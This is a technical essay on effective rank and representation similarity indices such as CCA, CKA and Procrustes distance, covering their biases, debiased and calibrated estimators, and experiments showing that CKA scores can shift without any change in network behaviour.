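VICReg is a useful test of the worry about Goodhart's law because its penalties act directly on the covariance of the embeddings. Thilak and colleagues trained VICReg networks with 32 combinations of settings and computed RankMe and LiDAR on the encoder's output. The tau between RankMe and accuracy was 0.45 after 20 passes through the data and 0.21 after 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

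One would expect this if training gradually raised rank in ways that don't help, although the experiment has no control group without the penalties. The practical damage was also modest, as choosing by RankMe lowered accuracy by 0 to 3.2 percentage points when only one setting varied. LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy when it was computed on high-dimensional VICReg embeddings rather than on the encoder's output.

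Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared penalties more directly. They trained a small vision transformer with a contrastive loss, a prediction loss and a penalty, and changed only the penalty. VICReg's variance and covariance terms gave an effective rank of 248.4, out of a maximum of 256, and a probe accuracy of 51.1%. A penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a spherical Gaussian distribution gave a rank of 87.5 and an accuracy of 55.0%. A third penalty, which pushes them towards a different distribution, gave a rank of 109.8 and an accuracy of 55.1%.

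The network with by far the highest rank was about four points worse. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suspect that the covariance penalty removes correlations that the prediction task needs, but didn't test this. They conclude that effective rank is "a collapse diagnostic, not a quality score". Even as a diagnostic it needs care, because when they replaced the contrastive loss with plain squared distance, the rank dropped to 9.4 but accuracy was still 49.2%, less than two points below the network with a rank of 248.4.

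There is also a report of success. *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* trains encoders for patient records with the penalty

‖Σ / tr(Σ) − I/d‖²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, tr(Σ) is the total variance, I is the identity matrix and d is the number of dimensions. The penalty is the sum of the squared shares of variance minus 1/d. The sum of squared shares is 1 divided by the participation ratio, so minimising the penalty is exactly the same as maximising the participation ratio. Besides the higher effective rank, the work reports better linear probes than those of supervised and self-supervised baselines.

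The flat spectrum's contribution is hard to determine because the full objective also rewards keeping the main directions stable between related records, such as two visits by the same patient. That second term favours information that persists over time, which could plausibly improve probe results by itself.

### Settings that change both rank and performance

Most of these comparisons vary a few settings of a single method. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed log of another agent's play, the correlation between effective rank and performance disappeared in a much broader comparison. Researchers had reported in 2020 that the effective rank of such agents' last hidden layer often collapsed during training, and that returns (the total reward an agent collects) fell with it. This seemed to suggest that raising the rank would raise returns.

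Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested that idea, mostly on Atari games, in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. They define effective rank differently, as the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of the total. This version is very sensitive to weak noise. In the 100-dimensional example, noise with a variance of only 0.01 in each unused direction raises it from 5 to 99.

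Gulcehre and colleagues found the expected positive correlation between effective rank and return when they tested one algorithm with small batches and a narrow range of learning rates. The correlation disappeared and almost reversed when they added more models and a wider range of settings. Some agents with collapsed ranks did as well as the best agents in the narrow comparison, and some with high ranks did badly.

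Their training curves suggest why the narrow comparison looked so convincing. An agent typically goes through three phases:

- The rank drops within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learns simple behaviours. This drop does no harm.
- The rank recovers as the agent learns more complex behaviours and its returns rise.
- In some settings the rank collapses again, and returns often collapse with it.

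An agent trained with a very low learning rate is still in the first phase when training ends, while one trained with a very high learning rate has already reached the last phase. Both have low ranks and low returns, and agents trained with intermediate learning rates have high ranks and high returns. Changing the learning rate alone can therefore produce a strong correlation between rank and returns, even if rank doesn't affect returns.

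The correlation between rank and performance also depends on the activation function. Gulcehre and colleagues trained agents with 256 combinations of settings on two games. In networks with ReLU units, higher rank went with higher returns. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, raised the rank by about 67 on average, but rank and returns were not correlated among the tanh networks. They attribute the late collapse in ReLU networks to "dead" units, which output zero for every input. Dead units lower the rank and reduce the network's capacity to learn, so they may explain the falls in both rank and returns. If so, raising the rank in some other way wouldn't revive the units.

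Results for language models are similar. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of text. They mainly studied the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activations into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The effective rank of the final activations themselves hardly varied between models and didn't account for the differences in performance.

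The best models tended to have a high rank, but so did many poor ones. Among the models with 28 million parameters, those with a loss near 5 had ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Larger batches consistently raised the rank without reliably improving the model. The loss on ordinary text predicted the loss on unfamiliar text better than rank did, and it is just as easy to compute.

Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined well-known evidence that low rank harms performance. Small models in the Pythia family get worse late in training, just as the rank of their unembedding matrix drops sharply. In a new model of the same size and nearly the same design, neither rank nor performance dropped this way. When they trained it on less text with small batches, its rank became very low, but its loss still didn't get worse.

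Low rank did matter in one of their tests, where they compressed the models by storing the weights with fewer bits. The models with the most collapsed matrices lost the most performance, even if they had done well before, so rank was linked to a sensitivity to compression that ordinary loss doesn't measure.

### Why extra directions help some probes and hurt others

These mixed results are less surprising if the benefit of a higher rank depends on the task, as in the earlier example of a probe with a penalty on large weights. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* works out the error of such a probe, known as ridge regression, which pays a penalty of μ times its squared weights. Let the representation have independent directions with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let the target depend on direction i with weight θᵢ. The penalty shrinks the probe's weights, so in each direction it misses a fraction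 μ/(λᵢ + μ) of the target. The extra error is

θ₁² × (μ/(λ₁ + μ))² + θ₂² × (μ/(λ₂ + μ))² + …

In the earlier example, the variances change from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8, which raises the effective rank. With μ = 1, the error rises from 0.128 to 0.207 if the target lies entirely in the first direction, and falls from 0.694 to 0.309 if it lies entirely in the second.

When a target uses both directions and their variances are 1.8 and 0.2, making the variances slightly more even reduces the error unless more than about 93% of the target's squared weight is in the stronger direction. At 1.2 and 0.8 the threshold is about 65%, and it approaches 50% as the variances become equal. Evening out a lopsided spectrum therefore helps nearly any target, but once the spectrum is fairly flat, whether further evening helps or hurts depends on the task. This fits the evidence from real networks quite well,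 since rank identifies badly collapsed networks better than it orders healthy ones, though trained networks need not follow this simple model.

The theorem also provides the best argument for a high rank. For a fixed total variance, equal variances minimise the error on the worst possible target. This is a reason to prefer a flat spectrum when a representation's future use is unknown, even though it won't be the best spectrum for most particular tasks. The whole effect depends on the penalty, and the extra error vanishes as μ approaches zero.

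In the ridge example, extra variance in one direction hurts only by taking variance from another. When training examples are limited, extra directions can also hurt by letting the probe memorise wrong labels. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) froze EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained linear probes on it using 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, after replacing 40% of the labels with wrong ones. A probe using all 1,280 directions classified 49.0% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 85.0% for a probe using only the 60 or so directions of highest variance.

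This is because these directions contain nearly all the information needed for the task. The top 40 account for 98.7% of the measured differences between the class averages, although the top 60 account for only 58.6% of the total variance. The remaining directions mostly let the probe fit the wrong labels. When the labels were correct, the probe did best with every direction, at 88.8%.

Wang and Zhang ran two controls that limit what one can conclude. First, they gave the probe random directions instead of the strongest ones, again choosing the number that worked best. This recovered 27 of the 36 lost points, so most of the benefit came from having fewer directions, regardless of which ones. Second, they kept all the directions and used some correctly labelled pictures to tune the penalty on large weights. This gave 85.9%, slightly better than the 85.3% from tuning both the penalty and the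 number of directions, so the extra directions harmed only a badly tuned probe. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, removing directions gained just 1.7 points at the same noise level.

### Opposite readings of the same number

Unlike Garrido and colleagues, some researchers who study language models see a high effective rank as a sign of noise. Wei and colleagues, who treat a larger drop in rank during training as better, tested five OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. On questions about everyday physical reasoning, the drop in rank grew from 4.6 to 7.3 as accuracy rose from 62% to 77%.

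Five models of increasing size are weak evidence, since almost anything that grows with size will correlate with accuracy. Rank could also fall further in bigger models because they start from a higher rank before training. The baseline also matters, because learning anything is likely to lower the high rank of an untrained network, as it did in the forecasting models of Roger and colleagues. Garrido and colleagues compare trained networks with each other, where the main danger is that training has removed too many directions, so both readings can be right about their own comparisons.

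*Latent Thinking Optimization* compares activity within a single trained model, so model size does not confound the comparison. The model, Huginn-3.5B, is a language model that works through a problem in 32 internal steps before it writes an answer. On school mathematics and programming problems, the activity that led to correct answers had a lower effective rank than the activity that led to wrong ones. In the paper's interpretation, the lower rank reflects less noise.

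It also reports that the activity behind correct answers had higher entropy, and interprets that as richer information. Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, so the two measures would rise and fall together if they came from the same spectrum. They must therefore come from different matrices or different ways of scaling them, and whether correct answers came from more or less varied activity depends on the calculation used.

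## Representation similarity indices: what they compare and what they ignore

Effective rank describes a single representation. To determine whether two networks differ, researchers usually use a similarity index.

### Why units can't be compared one by one

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output doesn't change. Two networks trained from different random weights therefore have no reason to compute the same feature in the same position, and the simplest index, which compares units by position, can miss features that both networks compute. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this lack of correspondence between units as a key challenge in analysing hidden representations.

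Similarity indices compare whole layers instead of matching each unit to its closest counterpart, because one network may spread over ten units what another computes in one. Both layers must be evaluated on the same inputs in the same order, but most indices allow them to have different numbers of units.

Researchers use similarity indices to measure diversity by treating low similarity as high diversity. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) lists CKA as a measure of "representation (activation) diversity". *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) scores an ensemble by its average CKA over all pairs of members and all layers, and treats lowering that average as a way to make the members more diverse. Yunis also penalizes CKA during training, but compares the new network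 with only one randomly chosen earlier member at each step, because using all of them would take too much memory or disk space.

A low score shows that two layers arrange the inputs differently, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their models make different errors, which is what an ensemble needs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 91 pairs of language models and argues that choosing ensemble members for low CKA has little to do with whether their errors differ.

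### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a classical method for comparing two sets of variables, here the units of two layers. After subtracting each unit's mean, one proceeds as follows:

1. Find a weighted sum of the first layer's units and a weighted sum of the second layer's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs.
2. Find the next most strongly correlated pair of sums, requiring each to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer.
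3. Continue until there is one pair for every unit in the smaller layer, then average the correlations or their squares.

The result lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix doesn't change the result, because every weighted sum of the new units is also a weighted sum of the old ones. This invariance seems desirable, since the next layer can undo the multiplication.

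CCA gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the strongest one, so two variants were designed to limit the influence of noise. SVCCA, from 2017, keeps only the strongest directions of each representation, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. PWCCA, from 2018, keeps all the directions but gives more weight to correlations whose weighted sums overlap more with the first layer's units. As Klabunde and colleagues note, this makes PWCCA asymmetric, so the score depends on which layer comes first.

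### When there are more units than inputs

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that an index unchanged by any invertible linear map of the activations can't tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Suppose two layers have p units each, and each layer's activations for n inputs form a matrix with n linearly independent rows, which requires p to be at least n. Adding p − n more linearly independent rows to each matrix gives two square, invertible matrices, X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and multiplying the first layer's activations by A gives the second layer's. The index must therefore give both layers the same score against any third.

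With 1,000 photographs and 2,000 units, a trained network, an untrained network and a table of random numbers would normally all count as equivalent. An ensemble would appear to have no diversity, whatever its members had learned.

Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA ignores how much a network's activations vary along each direction, which carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions, and networks trained from different random weights tend to develop similar high-variance directions. CCA can't distinguish two networks that agree only on their highest-variance directions from two that agree only on their lowest-variance ones. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that an index should ignore rotations and overall scaling, but not every invertible linear map.

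### CKA by hand

CKA meets this requirement by comparing pairs of inputs. The linear version has four steps:

1. Subtract each unit's mean.
2. For each representation, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. Call the tables K and L.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results.
4. Divide by the square root of the sum of squares of K, and by the same quantity for L.

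In symbols,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

The earlier four-input example is a convenient test. Halving its activity along the stronger direction, which raised the effective rank from 1.65 to 2, gives the second representation below.

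| Input | Original | Stronger direction halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, 3) | (0, 2) |
| C | (−1, −3) | (0, −2) |
| D | (−3, −1) | (−2, 0) |

The means are already zero. In the original representation, the dot product of each input with itself is 10. It is 6 for the pairs AB and CD, −6 for AC and BD, and −10 for AD and BC. In the second representation, it is 4 for each input with itself, −4 for AD and BC, and 0 for every other pair. Each pair of different inputs appears twice in a table, so the products of matching entries in the two tables add up to 4 × 40 + 4 × 40 = 320. The squared entries add up to 8 × 100 + 8 × 36 = 1,088 for the original and 8 × 16 = 128 for the second representation. CKA is therefore 320/√(1,088 × 128), or about 0.86.

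CCA gives exactly 1 for the same pair because an invertible map connects them. The other rescaling from that example, which shrank the weaker direction tenfold, has a CKA of about 0.97 with the original and 0.71 with the representation above. All three versions contain the same information, but their pairwise diversity, defined as 1 − CKA, ranges from 0.03 to 0.29.

Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of how similar two inputs are, and then centres the tables by removing their row and column averages. The usual choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs' activations. A small σ makes the score depend mostly on close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so that rescaling all the activations has no effect. They found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most experiments.

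### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection that brings one representation as close as possible to the other, and measures the mismatch that remains:

d = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*).

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared activations, and ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The distance is 0 when the representations match up to rotation, and it has no upper limit. In the example, the three quantities are 40, 16 and 24, so the distance is √8, or about 2.8.

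The distance depends on scale. It is about 57 between the original representation and a copy ten times as large, while CKA between the two is 1. Dividing each representation by its total size first removes this effect.

| Index | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scaling | Ignores every invertible linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions |
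| PWCCA | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBF CKA | Yes | If σ scales with the distances | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after rescaling | No |

### What a CKA score responds to

Kornblith and colleagues tested these indices, except the Procrustes distance, by training ten copies of a small image classifier, each starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time. The two forms of CCA found it 1.4% and 10.6% of the time, the two forms of SVCCA 9.9% and 15.1%, and PWCCA 11.1%.

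CKA didn't always do best. In a comparison on translation models using 75,804 tokens, all the indices did reasonably well, and at one of the four points where activations were recorded, PWCCA reached 96.1% against 86.0% for linear CKA. More importantly for diversity, the test shows that CKA can recognise layers that should be alike, but not what a low score means or whether one layer could replace the other, which researchers test by model stitching.

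CKA also weights each direction by its variance, so it can miss differences in low-variance directions. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 100, and each has 50 other directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to any in the other network. Their CKA is 100²/(100² + 50), or about 0.995. If those weak directions are features that matter on later tasks, CKA misses nearly all of the networks' functional diversity. Effective rank has roughly the opposite weakness, since many weak directions can dominate it.

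*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating features or scaling them unequally also changes linear CKA, and that the score can stay well below 1 even when two networks represent exactly the same essential features.

### Why unrelated networks can score 0.5

All of this assumes the true CKA is known, but in practice researchers estimate it from a limited number of inputs. The standard formula then gives unrelated representations a positive score.

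Let X and Y be two tables of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each with n rows (inputs) and p columns (units). Centring makes little difference when n is large. Each diagonal entry of K is the dot product of a row of X with itself, a sum of p squares, so it is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of independent numbers, so its mean is 0 and its mean square is p. The same holds for L.

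In the numerator, each of the n diagonal entries contributes about p × p, and the off-diagonal products average out, leaving np². The sum of squares of each table is about n × p² from the diagonal plus n² × p from the rest, or np(p + n). The denominator is the square root of the product of two such sums, so it is also np(p + n). Therefore

CKA ≈ np² / (np(p + n)) = p/(p + n).

With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.5. This is because every input is similar to itself in every representation, so the diagonals of the similarity matrices agree even when the other entries don't.

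| Inputs | CKA of unrelated layers, 512 units | CKA of unrelated layers, 4,096 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

This bias makes networks look more alike than they are, but it can also create an apparent gain in diversity. For two unrelated 4,096-unit layers, 1 − CKA rises from 0.20 to 0.71 when the number of inputs increases from 1,000 to 10,000, even though the networks have not changed. Replacing these layers with 512-unit ones would have a similar effect.

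The bias is largest for random numbers with equal variance in every direction. If the variance is uneven, the same derivation gives a bias of roughly γ/(γ + n), where γ is the participation ratio. A wide layer that uses only a few directions therefore has a much smaller bias than an equally wide layer that uses all of them evenly.

Small samples are still common. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that REEF, a method for identifying which language model another was derived from, computes CKA from only 200 inputs. Small batches also inflate similarity penalties used in training. With 128 inputs and 512 units, unrelated random representations would have a CKA of 0.8, so the penalty would act on similarity that is mostly an artefact of the batch size.

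### Removing the diagonal

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated the bias with random matrices. They compared a fixed matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with others of the same number of inputs but between 10 and 250,000 units. For layers of different widths p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes 1/√((1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂)), which predicts that CKA will rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Standard CKA rose steeply with the number of units, while a debiased version stayed at about zero at every width.

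Debiased CKA uses an estimator that Song and colleagues had published in 2007. First set the diagonals of K and L to zero. Let a be the sum of their entry-by-entry products, let s_K and s_L be the sums of all their entries, and let r be the sum, over inputs, of K's row total times L's row total. The estimator is

H(K, L) = [a + s_K s_L/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2r/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where the last two terms in the square brackets do the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). It normally lies between −1 and 1. In the four-input example it is 0.69 instead of 0.86, though four inputs are far too few for a reliable estimate of either.

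Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. With MEG recordings, standard CKA was the same before and after shuffling, so the apparent similarity did not depend on the pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI scans.

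Many researchers now use the debiased version of CKA. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports it for this reason, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses it with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units. The shuffled control in the second paper scored at most 0.00054, whereas the formula above predicts up to about 0.08 for standard CKA at these sizes.

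Debiased CKA corrects only for the limited number of inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this score underestimates similarity when one records only some of the units. If both full representations have participation ratio γ and one samples Q units from each, the expected score is roughly the true CKA divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. With a true CKA of 1 and γ = 100, the expected score is about 0.50 with 100 units and about 0.91 with 1,000.

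This matters most for brain recordings, where nobody can record every neuron. Researchers can usually record every unit in an artificial network, but the formula still applies if they treat a layer's units as random draws from a larger population of possible units. Narrow networks would then look more diverse than wide ones even if all their units came from the same population. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations, and this effect could explain part of their result.

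### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

The shuffled control can also serve as a correction for any index. In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed this procedure:

1. Compute the similarity score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one representation and recompute the score, for example 200 times.
3. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones, and find the threshold τ that about 5% of them exceed.
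4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. Identical representations still score 1.

Gröger and colleagues also correct for a bias that comes from depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. More layers mean more chances of a high score by luck, so deeper networks look more similar. The correction is to shuffle the inputs in the same way for all layers, take the highest score after each shuffle, and use those maxima to set the threshold.

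Calibration weakens some of the evidence that vision and language models come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, raw linear CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86, but calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45. Scores that compare only which inputs are nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85 after calibration. Much of the apparent loss of diversity among larger models was therefore due to their width and depth, although their representations did increasingly place the same inputs close together.

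A calibrated score of 0 means that the measured similarity is no greater than expected by chance in a sample of that size. Two similar networks can score 0 when there are too few inputs to detect their similarity, so a score of 0 doesn't show that networks are maximally diverse.

### CKA has no unbiased estimator

Debiased CKA is still somewhat biased. Its numerator can be unbiased, but CKA is a ratio of estimates, and such a ratio is generally biased even if each estimate is unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* (November 2026) that no other estimator can remove the bias completely.

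Their proof imagines two networks. Every unit of the first responds to inputs according to the same pattern. Each unit of the second follows that pattern with probability q, and otherwise follows another pattern that is uncorrelated with it. The true CKA is

q/√(q² + (1 − q)²).

Suppose we sample N units from the second network. Only the number that follow the first pattern gives information about q, and that number has a binomial distribution. The expected value of any estimator is therefore a polynomial in q. The true CKA isn't a polynomial in q, so no estimator can be unbiased over any range of q. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance.

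Xiong and colleagues analyse an alternative, the centered kernel distance (CKD), that avoids the division. After dividing K and L by their numbers of units and centring them, the squared distance is the average squared difference between their entries. It has an unbiased estimator, which leaves out every term in which the same input or the same unit would be compared with itself. With M inputs and N_X and N_Y units, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. The variance of the estimate is then at most a constant times

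CKD² × ε + ε².

The rate doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, so photographs don't need vastly more samples than simple patterns. But adding inputs alone eventually stops helping, because the terms for the units remain.

However, the distance depends on scale. Using the simple uncorrected formula, it is 3 between the two representations in the table of four inputs, but about 408 between the original and a copy ten times as large. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable and don't recommend the distance over other measures in general. It would be especially easy to inflate as a training target for diversity, since a network could increase its distance from the others just by making its activations larger.

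Better estimates of a similarity index also don't help when its true value changes for reasons unrelated to function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA of otherwise identical representations, and one can also deliberately manipulate the score without changing a network's behaviour.

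## Changing similarity scores without changing behaviour

A very simple change to a representation can push linear CKA close to zero, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). Take a centred representation and split its inputs into two groups. Leave the activations of one group, S, where they are, and shift those of every other input by the same distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

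ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/(average of ‖x‖²) × √PR,

where ρ is the share of inputs in S, m is the average activation vector of S, x runs over the activation vectors of all inputs, and PR is the participation ratio of the original.

CKA compares tables of dot products. After a very large shift, the copy's table contains little except which group each input belongs to, so the CKA score approaches a limit that depends on how strongly the original representation already separated the two groups.

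The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 when half the inputs are left unmoved and close to 0 when only a few are. The ratio ‖m‖²/(average of ‖x‖²) divides the squared distance between the group's average and the overall average by the average squared distance of an input from the overall average. For a large random group it is close to 0, because the group's average is close to the overall one. The factor √PR is at least 1, so it can only raise the product, and it reaches 10 in a layer that spreads its variance evenly over 100 directions.

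In the four-input example, the average squared length is 10 and √PR is about 1.21. If A and B stay and C and D move, m is (2, 2) and the limit is 0.8 × 1.21, or about 0.97. CKA hardly changes because A and B were already far from C and D. If A and C stay, the limit is about 0.24, and if A and D stay, it is exactly 0. How much a shift lowers the score therefore depends on which inputs move, and one can choose a group that lowers it a lot.

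The group can also be a single input. With 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1 − ρ) is then 1/9,999. If that input has an activation vector of ordinary length and the participation ratio is 100, the limit is about 0.001. Moving one input far enough therefore makes two representations look unrelated, even though the other 9,999 inputs keep the same arrangement.

As with the noise directions that inflated effective rank, the shift doesn't affect the next layer if that layer has no weight in that direction. For example, if a unit responds to every picture of a cat but its outgoing weights are zero, making its response a thousand times larger changes CKA a lot without changing the output. Even a classifier that uses the shifted activations may be unaffected. If a flat boundary separates the two groups, moving one group parallel to the boundary doesn't change the margin between them.

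Copying units has a similar effect without any outliers. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplication alone can bring the linear CKA of two networks that compute the same function arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose both networks compute two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has k copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and k of the second. Dividing each copy's outgoing weight by k keeps the output the same. Their CKA is 2k/(k² + 1), which is about 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred.

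### From point clouds to a trained network

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a second cube right beside it. They then moved the second cube in a random direction and used CKA to compare the result with the original data. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, although the points within each cube had not moved relative to one another and the two cubes were still separate.

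The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 here and a score below 0.2 once the shift exceeds about 11. That shift is smaller than the typical distance between two random points in one cube, which is about 13. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell, unless the kernel was so narrow that it compared only very close neighbours, a version Davari and colleagues consider much less informative.

They also took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and shifted the activations of one whole class in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA dropped towards 0, yet a single linear classifier still labelled both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of a single picture out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but only when the shift was much larger.

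In these tests the researchers made the shifts by hand. To see whether training could manipulate the score without hand-designed shifts, they took a CIFAR-10 network with 85.9% accuracy and computed the CKA between every pair of its layers. They then continued training with two loss terms, one that kept the outputs close to the originals and one that pushed the table of CKA scores towards a chosen target. Whenever accuracy dropped too far, the procedure reduced the weight on the second term.

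| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Make the first and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Make all layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Make all layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Training could even make the network's CKA tables look like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the predictions stayed the same, since two networks can get different pictures wrong. But the loss also penalised differences between the new outputs and the old ones, so large changes in behaviour seem unlikely.

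Davari and colleagues found that in the last hidden layer of the network trained to make all layers similar, many pictures from one class had moved far away from everything else in a single direction. The optimiser found this shift without being told to, and the theorem explains why it raises CKA. If two layers move the same group of inputs far away, the split between that group and the rest dominates both tables of dot products, and CKA approaches 1. CKA would be close to 0 if the two layers moved unrelated groups.

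They don't conclude that earlier studies using CKA are wrong, because the problematic changes need not occur in many applications. But they note that some do occur naturally, citing a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that a few dominant inputs caused the high CKA between the later layers of large networks. They advise particular care when one doesn't know or control how a model was trained. That caution applies even more when CKA is part of a diversity penalty.

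### High similarity without the task's information

Conversely, a high similarity score can hide a functional difference, which also matters for measuring diversity. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) used gradient descent to adjust tables of random numbers until they closely matched recordings from monkeys' brains, according to a chosen similarity index. During the optimization, they tested how well a linear classifier could read the monkeys' task variables from the adjusted numbers.

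In one of the five sets of recordings, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Data with a CKA close to 1 still contained less information than the recordings about which feature mattered on a given trial. No single score was a safe threshold for every index either. In another set, the score at which the data contained 90% of the available task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the index.

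Cloos and colleagues trace this to CKA's bias towards high-variance directions. If noise of equal variance replaces one principal direction, with variance λₖ, and everything else stays the same, then

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Suppose a representation has two directions, one with 90% of the variance and the other with 10% and everything the task needs. Replacing the second direction with noise destroys the task information, but CKA only falls to about 0.99. Angular Procrustes similarity, a rescaled version of the Procrustes distance on which 1 means identical, falls to about 0.71. On one dataset, the researchers optimised pairs of similarity indices together and found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

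These results come from tables of numbers fitted to a target, not from trained networks, so they show what is possible for a given score, and real networks may rarely come close to it. However, Davari and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in real networks. They compared a normal CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The early layers had fairly high CKA, but their filters looked very different, and linear probes confirmed that the features weren't equally useful.

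Training for similarity can also raise the score without producing the intended benefit. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) reports an attempt to make representations of neural activity from different subjects more alike. Training raised CKA within the training batches, but agreement on held-out data fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the weight on the similarity term increased from 0 to 30. This agreement was measured by correlating the tables of pairwise similarities.

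### Why function and representation come apart

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that a network's representation can change while its function stays the same, so a better index than CKA would not remove the problem, even if it fixed these cases. The paper analyses networks with two linear layers, W₁ and W₂, and describes every pair of weights that achieves the lowest possible training error.

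The earlier example of inserting Q and Q⁻¹ between two such layers gives only part of this freedom. Inputs usually also vary in ways that don't matter for the task. The first layer can pass this irrelevant variation on, and the second can discard it or cancel it out. Together, these freedoms allow almost any arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the hidden activity trace the outline of an elephant without changing the outputs on the training data. Conversely, changing only W₂ alters the function but not the hidden representation.

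One might hope that good networks at least have to represent the task in a particular way. Braun and colleagues show that neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs ensures this. If independent noise of variance σ² disturbs the inputs, the expected loss is

(σ²/2) × ‖W₂W₁‖² + constant.

This depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the network's overall function, so it is the same for every choice of W₁ and W₂ with that product.

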